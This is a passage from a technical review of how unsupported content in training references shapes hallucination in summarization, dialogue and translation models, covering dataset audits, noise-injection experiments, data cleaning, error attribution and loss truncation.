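Another difficulty is that the references came from the training data and the outputs from the test data. If the test conversations prompted more small talk, the models would seem to amplify noise even if they produced no more of it than the test references contained. For *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), annotators rated references and outputs from the same test sets, with 200 examples per system and five annotators per example. The next table gives the share of understandable outputs that the source did not fully support. It leaves out models that were not given the source or had no fine-tuning, and a model with control tags like CTRL's, whose share was 7.6% on Wizard of Wikipedia.

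| Test set | References | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia, replies to questions | 84.4% | 39.9% to 80.2% |
| CNN/DM | 45.9% | 0.6% to 12.8% |
| QReCC | 12.2% | 12.1% and 12.8% |

None of these models clearly amplified the unsupported content in its references. On QReCC, a dataset of conversational question answering, the two fine-tuned models matched their references almost exactly, as expected if they imitate the data and nothing else goes wrong. The rates on CNN/DM are low largely because of copying, and the model with 0.6% only selects sentences from the article. The Wizard of Wikipedia result is the hardest to reconcile with Dziri and colleagues, because the dataset is the same and even the weakest model did slightly better than the references. The annotators saw only turns that followed a question, and people may answer a question such as "Do you surf?" more personally than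 they respond to other turns. That could explain the high rate in the references, but not why T5, a pretrained network fine-tuned on the same data, scored only 60.2% on such turns.

A later experiment by some of the same researchers is also evidence against the idea that models generally amplify the unsupported content in their training data. For FaithDial, Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues audited a much larger part of Wizard of Wikipedia, including its validation and test data, and found that 71.4% of the responses were hallucinated. They also trained T5 on each of the three original datasets and had three people rate 200 of its responses for each. On Wizard of Wikipedia, 48.0% of T5's responses were hallucinated, far below the rate in the references. The rates were 68.4% on CMU-DoG and 71.4% on TopicalChat, both within sampling error of the reference rates from the earlier study. An ordinary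 model trained on WikiBio was probably also unfaithful less often than its references. Filippova's raters judged 51% of its sentences faithful and another 16% mostly faithful, so its unfaithful rate was between 33% and 49%, compared with 62% for the references. But her raters accepted ordinary background knowledge as support, and the workers who rated the references for Dhingra and colleagues may not have.

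The 19-point excess was measured for GPT-2 with a particular decoder, so it should not be quoted as a general property of models trained on noisy dialogue. The rate of unsupported content in the references is also uncertain. Four audits of Wizard of Wikipedia put it at 62.0%, 71.4%, 74.4% and 84.4%, a wider range than the excess. This uncertainty doesn't invalidate the GPT-2 result, because the same two people labeled GPT-2's responses and the references they were compared with. But the comparison for T5 subtracts one team's reference rate from another team's model rate, and a difference calculated that way can easily be wrong by ten points or more.

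GPT-2 and DoHA learned from the same Wizard of Wikipedia responses and used the same decoding method, yet their rates of unsupported content were almost 13 points apart. Noise in the references cannot account for that difference. The networks, their pretraining or how they processed the snippet must have contributed, but the experiment does not show which.

A model can also amplify one type of error while its overall rate of unfaithful output stays close to that of its references. The four summarizers that Maynez and colleagues tested on 500 XSum articles produced unfaithful summaries 73.1% to 79.3% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the references. But the models misrepresented the article in 16.9% to 19.9% of summaries, more than twice as often as the journalists who wrote the references (7.4%), and added outside material slightly less often. The journalists' additions are presumably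 true, since they knew the story. The models had also learned to add details, but all three annotators agreed that an unfaithful summary was nonetheless true in only 3% to 11% of cases.

The best evidence that noisy references are not the only cause of errors comes from FaithDial, a dataset with few such references. Its workers rewrote 84.7% of the expert's responses in their selection from Wizard of Wikipedia, removing whatever the snippet did not support and admitting ignorance where it held no answer. Three new workers checked 500 edited responses and found only 5.6% hallucinated. T5 trained on the edited data still hallucinated in 23.2% of its responses, almost 18 points more than the references. When the references were noisy, the same network had hallucinated less often than they did. This pattern makes sense if a model makes errors of its own that the noise normally hides. When most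 references are unsupported, a model can beat them just by relying on the snippet, but when nearly all are clean, any mistake it makes counts as amplification. The decoder might still account for some of the 18 points, and people may judge a model's clumsier sentences more harshly.

A cleaner test would have the same annotators rate references and outputs for the same sources, with outputs sampled from the model's full probability distribution. A well-calibrated model should then produce unsupported content at the same rate as its references. A higher rate would show that training had failed to reproduce the data, but not whether the cause was exposure bias or a lack of capacity.

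### Have references become cleaner?

It is unclear whether the rate of unsupported content in references has fallen since these audits. FaithDial shows that people can reduce the rate to a few percent by editing, but most recent audits concern test data, and few report a comparable figure.

The lowest recent figure, 4%, comes from question answering. For *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), one of the researchers checked 200 sets of passages from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The passages clearly supported the reference answer in 88% of cases, contained it but made it easy to miss in 8%, and failed to support it in 4%. An automatic search had found the answer's words in every set, including the eight that did not support the answer. Short answers leave little room for additions, so we can infer little from this low rate about summaries or conversations. *Evaluation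 of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) re-annotated its test set by hand after finding unjustified and missing reference answers, but does not report how many answers were unjustified.

For summaries, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, split human references and the output of five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, into individual claims. They used four automatic methods to check each claim against the source alone. On four of their five datasets, about 15% to 20% of the claims in the human references lacked support. The figure was 31% on the fifth, SciNews, which pairs research papers with summaries for a general audience. It fell greatly once the checkers could consult the web, because the science writers, like the BBC's journalists, had added true background.

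These percentages are much lower than 76.9%, but they are compatible with no improvement, because they count claims and the XSum audit counted whole summaries. If a summary makes ten claims and each has an independent 15% chance of being unsupported, the summary has about an 80% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim.

Developers now often have a language model write the training data, so the references contain unsupported claims at the rate that model produces them. In the comparison by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, the rate of unsupported claims in the five models' summaries was about 6 points higher than in the human references on four datasets, and about 5 points lower on SciNews. Replacing the human references with model-written ones would have made most of these datasets slightly noisier. The collections that researchers use to test detectors also contain a good deal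 of unsupported text. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) reports that hallucinated sentences made up about 18% of all sentences in one set of meeting summaries and 26% in a set of short answers. However, these sets are meant for testing, and their rates may not resemble those of data that a developer has filtered for training.

One audit, *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), did examine model-written training data directly. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on answers written by Google's Gemini and found that the model had become less reliable. It then looked up training answers on the same topics as four of the model's errors, and found all four types of error there. For example, the model had described a nonexistent Bachelor of Medicine at Stanford, and Gemini's answers described a nonexistent one at Oxford.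 But the audit checked Gemini's answers against the facts, not against a source that Gemini had been given, and it started from known errors instead of a random sample. The result shows that a model can inherit another model's fabrications, but not how common they were in the data.

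## What models learn from unsupported references

An error can occur in both the training data and the output without one having caused the other. Experiments that change only the training data give stronger evidence of causation.

### Adding wrong translations to clean data

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, started with 160,000 German–English sentence pairs from a standard dataset, IWSLT 2014. They added about 21,000 wrong pairs, which made up some 12% of the resulting training data. The added sentences came from a larger collection, WMT 2014, and the researchers paired them in four patterns, training a separate model on each:

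- Unique–unique: 21,000 different sources, each with a different, unrelated target.
- Unique–repeat: 21 targets, each repeated 1,000 times with a different, unrelated source every time.
- Repeat–unique: 21 sources, each repeated 1,000 times with a different, unrelated target every time.
- Repeat–repeat: 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times.

A fifth model was trained without added noise. All five translated the same 21 German sentences. The models trained on repeated sources had seen these sentences with wrong translations, and the other three had never seen them. The researchers read the output and distinguished detached hallucinations, which are fluent but unrelated to the source, from oscillatory ones, which also repeat the same phrases. The table's last column gives each model's BLEU score on the ordinary IWSLT test set. BLEU measures overlap with reference translations.

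| Added pairs | Translations of the 21 sentences | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | 33.65 |
| Unique–unique | 7 detached | 33.75 |
| Unique–repeat | 9 hallucinated, 8 of them copies of a training target | 33.26 |
| Repeat–unique | 16 oscillatory | 34.03 |
| Repeat–repeat | All 21 wrong targets reproduced exactly | 33.89 |

One of the sentences says that a situation is unpleasant and that "we" want to avoid it in future. The model trained without added noise translated it correctly. The unique–repeat model produced a sentence about a football player's victory, and the repeat–unique model began "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and continued in the same way.

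Likelihood training should produce these patterns. If a source always has the same wrong target in the training data, the model learns to give that target a probability near one. In the unique–repeat data, every WMT source is paired with one of the same 21 targets, so the model gives each of the 21 a far higher probability than any other sentence when it translates a new source of that kind. When one source has a thousand unrelated targets, the model can learn little beyond which phrases are common in English, and a decoder that searches for the most probable sentence may string those phrases together. Raunak and colleagues similarly suggest that pairing one source with many unrelated targets makes the decoder unstable, but they leave a rigorous study of the mechanism to others.

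With only 21 test sentences, the difference between seven and nine hallucinations is not meaningful, but one between none and 16 is far too large to be chance. The same patterns were weaker in English-to-German translation, where the repeat–unique model produced ten oscillatory translations and the unique–repeat model copied two training targets.

The models learned to hallucinate on text like the noisy pairs, but the BLEU scores barely changed because the test set resembles the clean pairs, which the models learned to translate. The "12% noise" figure also understates how noisy the training data was for WMT text, where every sentence had a wrong translation.

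Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022), in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, added subtler errors to XSum. In about half of the training examples where both the article and the summary mentioned England, they changed "England" to "China" in the summary. They did the same with three other pairs of places, such as London and Belfast. The China error affected only 1.2% of the training data, yet the resulting summarizer sometimes wrote about China when the article was about England. As with the unsupported year in the London example, the error rate among similar articles is the important one, and here it was about half. A dataset with few unsupported references overall can therefore still teach a model a specific error.

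Noise can also pass from one model to the next. Developers often train a translation model on another model's output, so Raunak and colleagues had their models retranslate the original 160,000 training sentences. An automatic rule flagged 41 suspected hallucinations in the original data and 688 in the output of the unique–repeat model. It flagged 120 in the output of the model without added noise, and between 119 and 136 for each of the other noisy models. Only the unique–repeat noise clearly made a difference in this test, although the researchers describe the increases for all the noisy models as amplification caused by noise. However, the rule missed many oscillatory translations.

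### Cleaning descriptions of restaurants

The E2E dataset pairs lists of a restaurant's attributes, such as price range and type of food, with descriptions by crowdworkers. Up to 40% of the descriptions leave out an attribute or add one. In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) cleaned the data with a script that searched each description for attributes and rewrote the attribute list to match. If a worker had left out the price, for example, the script removed the price from the list.

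They trained a generator called TGen on the original data, on fully cleaned data, and on two partly cleaned versions. The table gives errors as a percentage of the attributes in the input, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Added | Missing | Wrong value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.06% | 15.77% | 0.11% | 15.94% |
| Only additions corrected | 0.01% | 13.08% | 0.00% | 13.09% |
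| Only omissions corrected | 0.14% | 2.26% | 0.22% | 2.61% |
| Fully cleaned | 0.20% | 0.56% | 0.21% | 0.97% |

Cleaning the training data reduced the total error by 94%, or by 97% (from 4.27% to 0.12%) when TGen also used a reranker, which chooses the candidate sentence that best matches the input. But almost all of the improvement came from fewer omissions. Omitting the price range makes a description incomplete, but not unfaithful in the sense of adding or misreporting something. TGen rarely added attributes even when trained on the noisy data, and it added slightly more after full cleaning.

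The cleaned training set also had 20% fewer descriptions, because the researchers removed examples that overlapped with the test set, and 8,362 distinct attribute lists instead of 4,862. Dušek and colleagues credit the improvement to the data's accuracy rather than its variety, because the model trained on cleaned data also did better on a cleaned test set. That comparison can't separate the two explanations, since the cleaned training data was both more accurate and more varied.

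Nie, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Recipe towards Reducing Hallucination in Neural Surface Realisation*, replaced the handwritten rules with a neural network that reads a description and infers the attributes. They first trained it on the noisy pairs, then repeatedly retrained it on the 40% of its own answers in which it was most confident. The share of mismatched training pairs fell from 35.5% to 16.3%. After training on the refined pairs, a basic generator left out or contradicted an attribute in 2% of its outputs, compared with 69% before. (The paper also gives the earlier figure as 374 of 630 outputs, which would be 59%.)

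Here, too, the outputs improved mostly in completeness. In human ratings of 100 outputs, missing attributes fell from 50.7% to 3.4%, added ones from 4.0% to 2.7%, and contradicted ones from 0.7% to zero. The E2E experiments mainly show that models learn to omit what their references omit, so they are weak evidence about invented content, even though both papers' titles refer to noise or hallucination in general.

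### Deleting references or rewriting them

For summaries, researchers usually delete bad examples, which can remove much of the training data. Guo and colleagues' consistency filter, described above, kept only 53.5% of CNN/DM. In 42 of the 45 languages in the multilingual XLSum data, the classifier that Aharoni and colleagues used classified fewer than half of the summaries as supported. Filtering left 557 of the 1,313 examples in Scottish Gaelic.

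In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) looked for names, dates and numbers in the references that did not appear in the source. They compared removing the sentences that contained them with removing the whole examples, fine-tuning BART on each version of two news summarization datasets and three text simplification datasets. The table gives the share of outputs with at least one unsupported name, date or number, with the number of training examples in parentheses.

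| Dataset | No deletion | Sentences deleted | Whole examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 68.1% (287,113) | 32.0% (285,160) | 66.7% (187,465) |
| XSum | 76.9% (204,045) | 70.0% (110,754) | 69.3% (110,745) |
| Cochrane (medical reviews) | 69.3% (3,568) | 42.1% (3,479) | 37.1% (245) |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7% (1,397) | 7.0% (907) | 9.7% (857) |
| ASSET (general sentences) | 17.0% (20,000) | 12.8% (18,690) | 22.3% (18,229) |

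On CNN/DM, deleting sentences from the references kept 99% of the examples and more than halved the rate of unsupported names, whereas deleting whole examples removed a third of the data and changed the rate little. But deleting sentences makes the references shorter. If the model then writes shorter summaries, it has fewer opportunities to include an unsupported name, so a fair comparison would need to match summary length. On the other datasets, neither form of deletion is consistently better. Each figure comes from one training run.

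The XSum result is weak evidence that cleaning barely helps, because the BART model in these experiments had already been fine-tuned on all of XSum. Deleting the unsupported references afterward could not undo what it had learned from them. The detector probably also overestimates unfaithfulness, at least on CNN/DM, where human judges found only 13.3% of PEGASUS's summaries unfaithful.

Rewriting an unsupported reference keeps the example and gives the model something better to imitate. Dziri and colleagues rewrote responses for FaithDial because deleting a turn can make a conversation incoherent, and the alternative is to discard the whole conversation. Human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of T5's replies on the FaithDial test set when it was trained on the original Wizard of Wikipedia responses, and in 23.2% when it was trained on the rewritten ones, although FaithDial is only a third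 as large.

The dataset's smaller size is unlikely to explain such a large drop, though only training a model on a random third of the original data could rule it out. Copying does not explain the drop either. The workers were told to paraphrase, so their responses reuse shorter stretches of the snippet than the originals do, and raters judged the new model's replies to be less copied. An automatic classifier trained on FaithDial's own labels measured a much larger improvement, from 46.5% to 4.3%, but it may have learned to recognize the style of the rewritten responses, so the human figures are more reliable.

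The improvement also appeared on datasets that the workers had not edited, so it does not come only from learning which facts occur in one dataset. On TopicalChat, T5 trained on FaithDial hallucinated in 41.0% of its replies, compared with 71.4% for T5 trained on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, the rates were 48.4% and 68.4%.

Rewriting unsupported replies can teach a model what to say when the source gives no answer. In a sample of 45 FaithDial conversations, 48% contained a question or remark that the bot could not answer from the snippet. The workers wrote replies that admit this and then offer something from the snippet. In one, the bot explains that it cannot surf and then describes what surfers do. If the workers had deleted the unsupported replies instead, the model would have had fewer examples of how to respond in these cases.

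This may also be why the order of training mattered less here than it seems to have for XSum. T5 trained first on Wizard of Wikipedia and then on FaithDial hallucinated in 20.9% of replies, about the same as T5 trained on FaithDial alone. FaithDial's rewritten replies directly counter the earlier habit of inventing personal experiences. A filtered set of XSum summaries contains no invented details, but also few examples of how to write a summary when an expected detail is missing.

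### Tracing an error to its references

Unlike the experiments so far, which start with the data, some research starts with an error in the output and looks for its origin. *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (King, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a BBC article about a football club signing a player. The reference calls him Brian Graham, a striker who joined on a free transfer, but the article doesn't mention his first name, his position or the lack of a fee. BART's summary calls him Scott Graham, a midfielder on loan until the end of the season.

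Most reference summaries about signings give the player's full name and position, whether or not the article does. In a sample of 43, all gave the full name and 88% gave the position. King and colleagues argue that a model will state a detail whenever its best guess is more probable than leaving the detail out. Suppose the article gives no position and the model assigns 35% to "midfielder", its best guess, 53% to all other positions together and 12% to mentioning none. A decoder that searches for the most probable summary will write "midfielder", even though that is more likely to be wrong than right according to the model's own probabilities.

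Two observations fit the explanation that unsupported references caused the errors, but neither shows that they did. In 20 summaries from each dataset, annotators found that 17.8% of the words in XSum references were unsupported, compared with 1.6% in CNN/DM. BART also overproduced common phrases, including the most common playing positions, as it would if it defaulted to the most likely guess. But any decoder that favors probable words will overproduce common ones, even with a model trained on perfect data. A better test would compare the positions in BART's summaries when the article states the position and when it doesn't.

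Tracing an error to the training data informally can be even less certain. In *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022), PEGASUS summarizes an article about the dangers of evacuating Americans and names Ivan Watson, who does not appear in the article. The suggested explanation is that Watson, a CNN correspondent, appears in other training articles about Yemen. This is plausible, but nobody tested it by removing those articles and retraining the model.

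Ladhak and colleagues developed a method that includes this check, called contrastive error attribution:

1. They collect a few of a model's errors and edit each one to make it correct, changing as little as possible.
2. They make two copies of the model from an early point in training. They train one briefly on the corrected outputs and the other on the errors.
3. They compare the loss of the two copies on every training example. An example supports the error if its loss is higher under the copy trained on the corrections.
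4. They train a classifier to distinguish the 500 examples with the highest scores from the 500 with the lowest, then use it to search the whole dataset.
5. They delete the examples it finds and train the original model again.

The method needs the corrected output because a training example about football raises the probability of many sentences about football, whether true or false. Comparing the error with a nearly identical correct sentence cancels most of this general effect and leaves the part specific to the mistake.

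They first tested the search on XSum with the inserted place names, where they knew which references were wrong. Their measure, average precision, is highest when all the wrong references rank above the others. The search averaged 93% across the four kinds of error. BM25, a standard search method based on shared words, scored 13%, and TracIn, which compares how two examples would change the model's parameters, scored 3%. Random guessing would score less than 1%.

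The more important test used real errors from BART, which named a person who was not in the article in 18.1% of its summaries after training on New York Times articles. Starting from 20 of these errors, the researchers used each search method to choose the same number of training examples to delete, then retrained BART without them. The table gives the new error rates.

| Search method | 20,000 deleted | 50,000 deleted |
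|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 17.2% | 17.9% |
| BM25 | 16.0% | 14.8% |
| BARTScore (similarity of the model's internal representations) | 15.0% | 14.3% |
| Contrastive error attribution | 11.9% | 5.2% |

This is a size-matched comparison, which many cleaning studies lack. Deleting 50,000 examples with TracIn hardly changed the error rate, so it mattered which examples were deleted, not just how many. A simple filter that removed the 23,000 examples whose references named someone absent from the article reduced the rate to 7.1%, but the filter used the same name-finding tool that graded the output.

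Because the model was retrained, this is stronger evidence of cause than a search that only finds similar examples. It shows that a group of references contributed to the errors, but not which reference produced which error. The largest deletion was about twice the size of the simple filter's, so it may have removed many sound summaries that named people. If the retrained model mentions fewer people, it will make fewer mistakes about them. Deletion also lowered ROUGE slightly, from 44.5 to 42.5.

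The method also worked on E2E, where Ladhak and colleagues started from only five errors. Deleting the examples that contrastive error attribution found lowered the error rate from 6.1% to 2.8%, while deleting an equal number chosen by TracIn lowered it only to 5.1%. Handwritten rules for finding bad examples worked better than either, lowering it to 1.4%.

### Learning from noisy references without imitating them

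Noisy references do less harm if the training method gives the model another signal about what is supported. Loss truncation does this by ignoring high-loss examples. *SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps every reference and adds deliberately worse alternatives. Its experiments use more recent models than most of those above, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

They first fine-tune the model by maximum likelihood on half of the training data. For each source in the other half, they generate an unfaithful text by mixing words from two models. About half the time or more, the next word comes from the fine-tuned model, which is given the source. Otherwise it comes from the original pretrained model, which is given only the words written so far, so its continuation is fluent but ungrounded. Finally, they use DPO to train the fine-tuned model to favor the reference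 over the generated text.

SCOPE raised Llama 2's average AlignScore, an automatic measure of support on a scale of 0 to 100, from 56.3 to 65.1 on XSum and from 46.9 to 58.2 on summaries of medical papers. Human judges compared 125 pairs of table descriptions and found the SCOPE version more faithful in 40.0% of cases, the ordinary fine-tuned version in 15.2%, and neither in the rest.

The additional training worked best when 40% to 60% of the words in the "unfaithful" texts came from the model without the source. When the proportion was low, the texts were too similar to good ones, and the trained model began to repeat itself. When it was very high, the texts were so unrelated to the source that rejecting them taught the model almost nothing, and its scores returned to those of ordinary fine-tuning. The additional training therefore helped only when the rejected texts were plausible.

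This experiment changes both the data and the objective, so it cannot isolate the effect of either. It does show that a model need not reproduce the unsupported content in its references at a fixed rate, because XSum's references were as noisy as before and were still used as the preferred texts. The model's output also matched those references less closely, and its ROUGE score on XSum fell from 34.9 to 27.6. Some of that drop is desirable when most references are unsupported, but ROUGE does not distinguish between losing invented details and losing useful ones. If the model also copied more from the article, that would explain part of the gain.

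### A threshold in a synthetic experiment

In the London example, the model adds an unsupported year as often as its references do. Other kinds of noise may have a less gradual effect. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) found an abrupt change in small transformers that learned arithmetic. They studied whether a model's answer follows from its written reasoning, not whether a text follows from a source document.

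Each training example had a problem, one reasoning step and an answer, such as 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96 (the arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96). The researchers randomly replaced a number in some of the problems and the first number in some of the reasoning steps, but left the answers unchanged. After training, they replaced that first number in the model's own reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model was ignoring the step and calculating the answer directly from the problem.

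The model used the reasoning steps when they contained little noise. Above a critical noise level, which depended on how noisy the problems were, it quickly began to ignore them. In one experiment, 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps were wrong. The model relied on the steps at first, then went through a period of uncertainty when the step and the problem disagreed, and finally relied on the problem alone. When the noise levels were reversed, it continued to use the steps.

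The change is abrupt because the model has two ways to find the answer, and noise determines which is more reliable. Wang and colleagues argue that models also tend to use the simpler calculation, which here is from the reasoning step. This would explain why the models kept using the reasoning step with some noise before switching. As predicted, they switched at a higher noise level when the researchers made the original problem harder.

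A summarizer also has two sources of information, the article and its knowledge of what such summaries usually contain. It might stop relying on the article once the references diverge from it often enough. But these transformers had only three layers and were never given a document, so their critical noise levels cannot be applied to summarization data.

### What remains after cleaning

Imperfect cleaning can still be effective. When Dušek and colleagues checked 200 of their cleaned examples by hand, they found that the script had misread at least one attribute in 19.5% of them, and 4.2% of attributes overall. Yet a manual check of 100 descriptions from TGen, trained on this data with its reranker, found no added, missing or wrong attributes. If errors are uncommon and scattered, a decoder that chooses the most probable wording can leave them out. The reverse happens with the football signings,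 where nearly all the references include the same kind of unsupported detail.

The benefit of cleaning also depends on the model. Dušek and colleagues trained another generator, SC-LSTM, on the same original and cleaned data as TGen. Its error rate fell only from 31.5% to 29.4%, so most of its errors did not come from the mismatches that the script had corrected. The researchers suspect that SC-LSTM depends more on replacing names and values with placeholders, and that their setup did too little of this.

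The errors that remain after the training data is cleaned are harder to explain in open-ended text. After training on FaithDial, T5's hallucination rate was still about four times that of the rewritten references. The New York Times summarizer, trained on data cleaned with the simple filter, still named people missing from the article in 7.1% of summaries. The data may still cause some of these summary errors, because Ladhak and colleagues found references with unsupported names that the filter's name-finding tool had missed.

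Models can also hallucinate after training on data with no added noise. Raunak and colleagues trained ten translation models on random subsets of the original IWSLT pairs. They called a pair memorized if models trained on it translated it much better than models that were not. They then added a common word to the start of each source sentence and checked whether the translation changed completely. This happened for 42 of the 100 most memorized sentences, but for only 2 of 100 others. The gap was much smaller, 8 versus 4, when they defined memorization by whether the model reproduced the whole reference exactly.

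Many of the memorized pairs were unusual rather than wrong, such as a sentence that repeats "gobble" four times. At least one pair in the original data was clearly wrong, with a German sentence about not knowing where "he" was and an English translation about solving a technological problem, but the models had barely memorized it. Removing unsupported references would therefore leave most of the fragile memorized pairs in place, because their problem is rarity.

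## How likelihood training responds to noisy references

Likelihood training heavily penalizes a model for assigning very low probability to any reference, even one of a kind that is rare in the data. Researchers have therefore tried to change the loss so that a model can ignore the references it predicts worst. This helps only if those references are the ones their sources don't support.

### The cost of ignoring 5% of the references

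Suppose that 5% of the references are unsupported and that a model gives them a total probability of 0.001. Let p(y) be the probability of an output y among the references, and q(y) its probability under the model. Two measures of how far apart p and q are:

- The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)), measured in nats. Log loss equals this divergence plus a constant that depends only on the data, so minimizing one minimizes the other.
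- The total variation distance is ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|, which is always between 0 and 1.

If the model reproduces the proportions within the supported and unsupported groups correctly, only the group totals matter:

KL = 0.95 ln(0.95/0.999) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.001) ≈ −0.048 + 0.196 = 0.148

Total variation = ½(|0.95 − 0.999| + |0.05 − 0.001|) = 0.049

| Probability given to unsupported references | KL divergence | Total variation |
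|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.041 | 0.040 |
| 0.001 | 0.148 | 0.049 |
| 0.000001 | 0.492 | 0.050 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0.050 |

If 5% of the references are unsupported and the model already gives them a small probability, each further tenfold cut in that probability adds about 0.115 nats to the KL divergence, which can grow without limit. The total variation distance never exceeds 0.05, however small the probability becomes.

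Kang and Hashimoto prefer total variation because it measures how easily a judge could tell the model's text from the references. If a text is equally likely to come from either, the best possible judge identifies its origin correctly with probability (1 + total variation)/2. For the model above, this probability is 52.5%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

But the first row of the table shows that total variation is also smallest when the model imitates the noise exactly. Total variation tolerates noise better only when the model cannot fit all the data. In Kang and Hashimoto's illustration, a single bell curve has to fit data with a main cluster at zero and a smaller, unwanted cluster to the right. Log loss places the curve between the two, so even the curve's most likely value is rare in the data. Total variation places it on the main cluster. A model that could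 represent both clusters would reproduce both under either measure.

### Loss truncation

Total variation is hard to minimize directly, so Kang and Hashimoto keep log loss and remove a share c of the training examples. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train normally on all the data. Losses mean little at the start of training, and even an unsupported headline can teach the model to write fluently.
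2. Record the losses of the last 10,000 examples and find the value that a share c of them exceed.
3. Continue training, but set the loss of every example above that value to zero. Update the value as training proceeds.

For their headline generator, the first step took 100,000 updates and the truncated training another 100,000.

The method comes with a guarantee. If T is the distribution of the references that remain after removing a share c, then

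(total variation between model and references)² ≤ ½ KL(T, model) + 2c + c².

This bound stays finite when the model gives the removed references zero probability, unlike the KL divergence from the full data. But it is loose. If the model fits the other 95% of the references perfectly and gives the unsupported 5% zero probability, the bound is √0.1025, or about 0.32, while the true distance is 0.05.

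The main experiment used c = 0.6, which makes 2c + c² equal to 1.56. Since total variation cannot exceed 1, the guarantee is then empty. (The paper defines c as the share removed, but it also tests values up to 0.9, which make more sense as the share kept. On that reading the bound is at least 0.98, which is hardly more informative.)

The guarantee holds whichever references the method removes, and it concerns distance from the original noisy data, so it does not ensure faithful output. The case for dropping high-loss examples is empirical. Among the 300 Gigaword headlines that Kang and Hashimoto sorted by hand, those requiring new facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. Over 80% of headlines with a loss above 40 required new facts.

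Truncation made the generator's headlines better but less varied. When headlines were sampled from each model's full distribution, truncation raised a quality score based on human judgments from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered a diversity score from 0.98 to 0.88.

To test factual accuracy, they combined truncation with a new decoding method, which samples many headlines and picks one at random from the most probable tenth. Crowdworkers rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. This system averaged 3.79, ahead of the human-written headlines (3.63) and of the normally trained model with beam search, a decoder that looks for the most probable sentence (3.51). The test did not include the normally trained model with the new decoder or the model trained with truncation with beam search, so the accuracy gain could come partly or wholly from decoding.

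### Truncation removes the minority

In the London example, loss truncation stops the model from adding an unsupported detail when the detail is uncommon, but reinforces the error when it is common. After normal training, the model adds a year 30% of the time, so on the choice of whether to include a year, a reference with one has a loss of −ln 0.3, or 1.20, and a reference without one has a loss of 0.36. Removing the 30% of references with the highest loss therefore removes all the unsupported ones and no others, and with further training the model stops adding years. If 60 of the 100 references had included a year, the losses would be 0.51 with the year and 0.92 without. Truncation would then remove the supported references first and teach the model to add a year every time.

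The same thing could happen with the football signings described earlier, where most references give the player's position, so a reference that leaves it out is the surprising one.

### What a summarizer learns early and late

In checkpoint experiments, Goyal and colleagues found that copying settled early in training while factual errors kept increasing on XSum. They also tracked the probability of individual words in the references, and report that models generally gave unsupported words lower probabilities than supported ones throughout training. For example, in an article about a suspect package at a political party's offices, the model soon gave the supported word "package" a high probability. It took longer to learn "Party", which they classify as unsupported, and never predicted it as confidently.

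This suggests stopping training early, but doing so can lower ROUGE, the usual measure of progress. BART's ROUGE score on XSum rose from 41.9 after a tenth of the training to 44.7 at the end, even as its factual errors became more common. Much of the reference content it learned to match later in training was presumably unsupported by the source articles.

On CNN/DM, the summarization model never learned to copy as little as its references do. Goyal and colleagues found that it became better at predicting the references that copy least, but still gave higher probabilities to those that copy most. Because the decoder searches for probable text, the summaries stayed close to the articles.

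They changed the loss in opposite ways for copying and for errors. To reduce copying on CNN/DM, they trained normally for 3,000 steps and then ignored the 20% of words with the lowest loss, which brought copying close to the level of the references. To get the reduction in errors on XSum described earlier, they trained normally for 5,000 steps and then ignored the 50% of words with the highest loss for another 5,000. They also tried dropping whole summaries, as Kang and Hashimoto do, but this did not reduce errors. They suggest that three or four wrong words in a 20-word summary change its average loss too little to stand out.

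Dropping individual words can leave part of an unsupported word in place and can also remove correct words. One reference says that the "Bristol flanker Jack Lam" has signed a contract "until 2018", but the article mentions neither his first name nor the year. The method dropped "Jack", "until" and "2018". It also dropped the first part of "flanker", another unsupported word, but kept the second part, "er", because it is easy to predict after the first. If the method drops half of a 20-word summary in which at most four words are wrong, at least six of the dropped words are correct.

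*Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared both kinds of truncation on 3,000 XSum articles. In the table, automatic classifiers estimate the share of sentences that the article supports and the share of names and other entities that are both unsupported and false. "New words" are words not in the article.

| Training | Supported sentences | False entities | New words | ROUGE |
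|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 34.6% | 17.2% | 27.9% | 45.1 |
| 30% of summaries dropped | 36.4% | 16.1% | 26.8% | 44.1 |
| 50% of summaries dropped | 37.5% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 43.7 |
| 70% of summaries dropped | 38.8% | 15.9% | 26.6% | 42.7 |
| 30% of words dropped | 34.7% | 16.6% | 28.0% | 43.3 |
| 50% of words dropped | 36.6% | 17.8% | 25.3% | 42.2 |
| 70% of words dropped | 41.7% | 19.9% | 24.0% | 35.5 |

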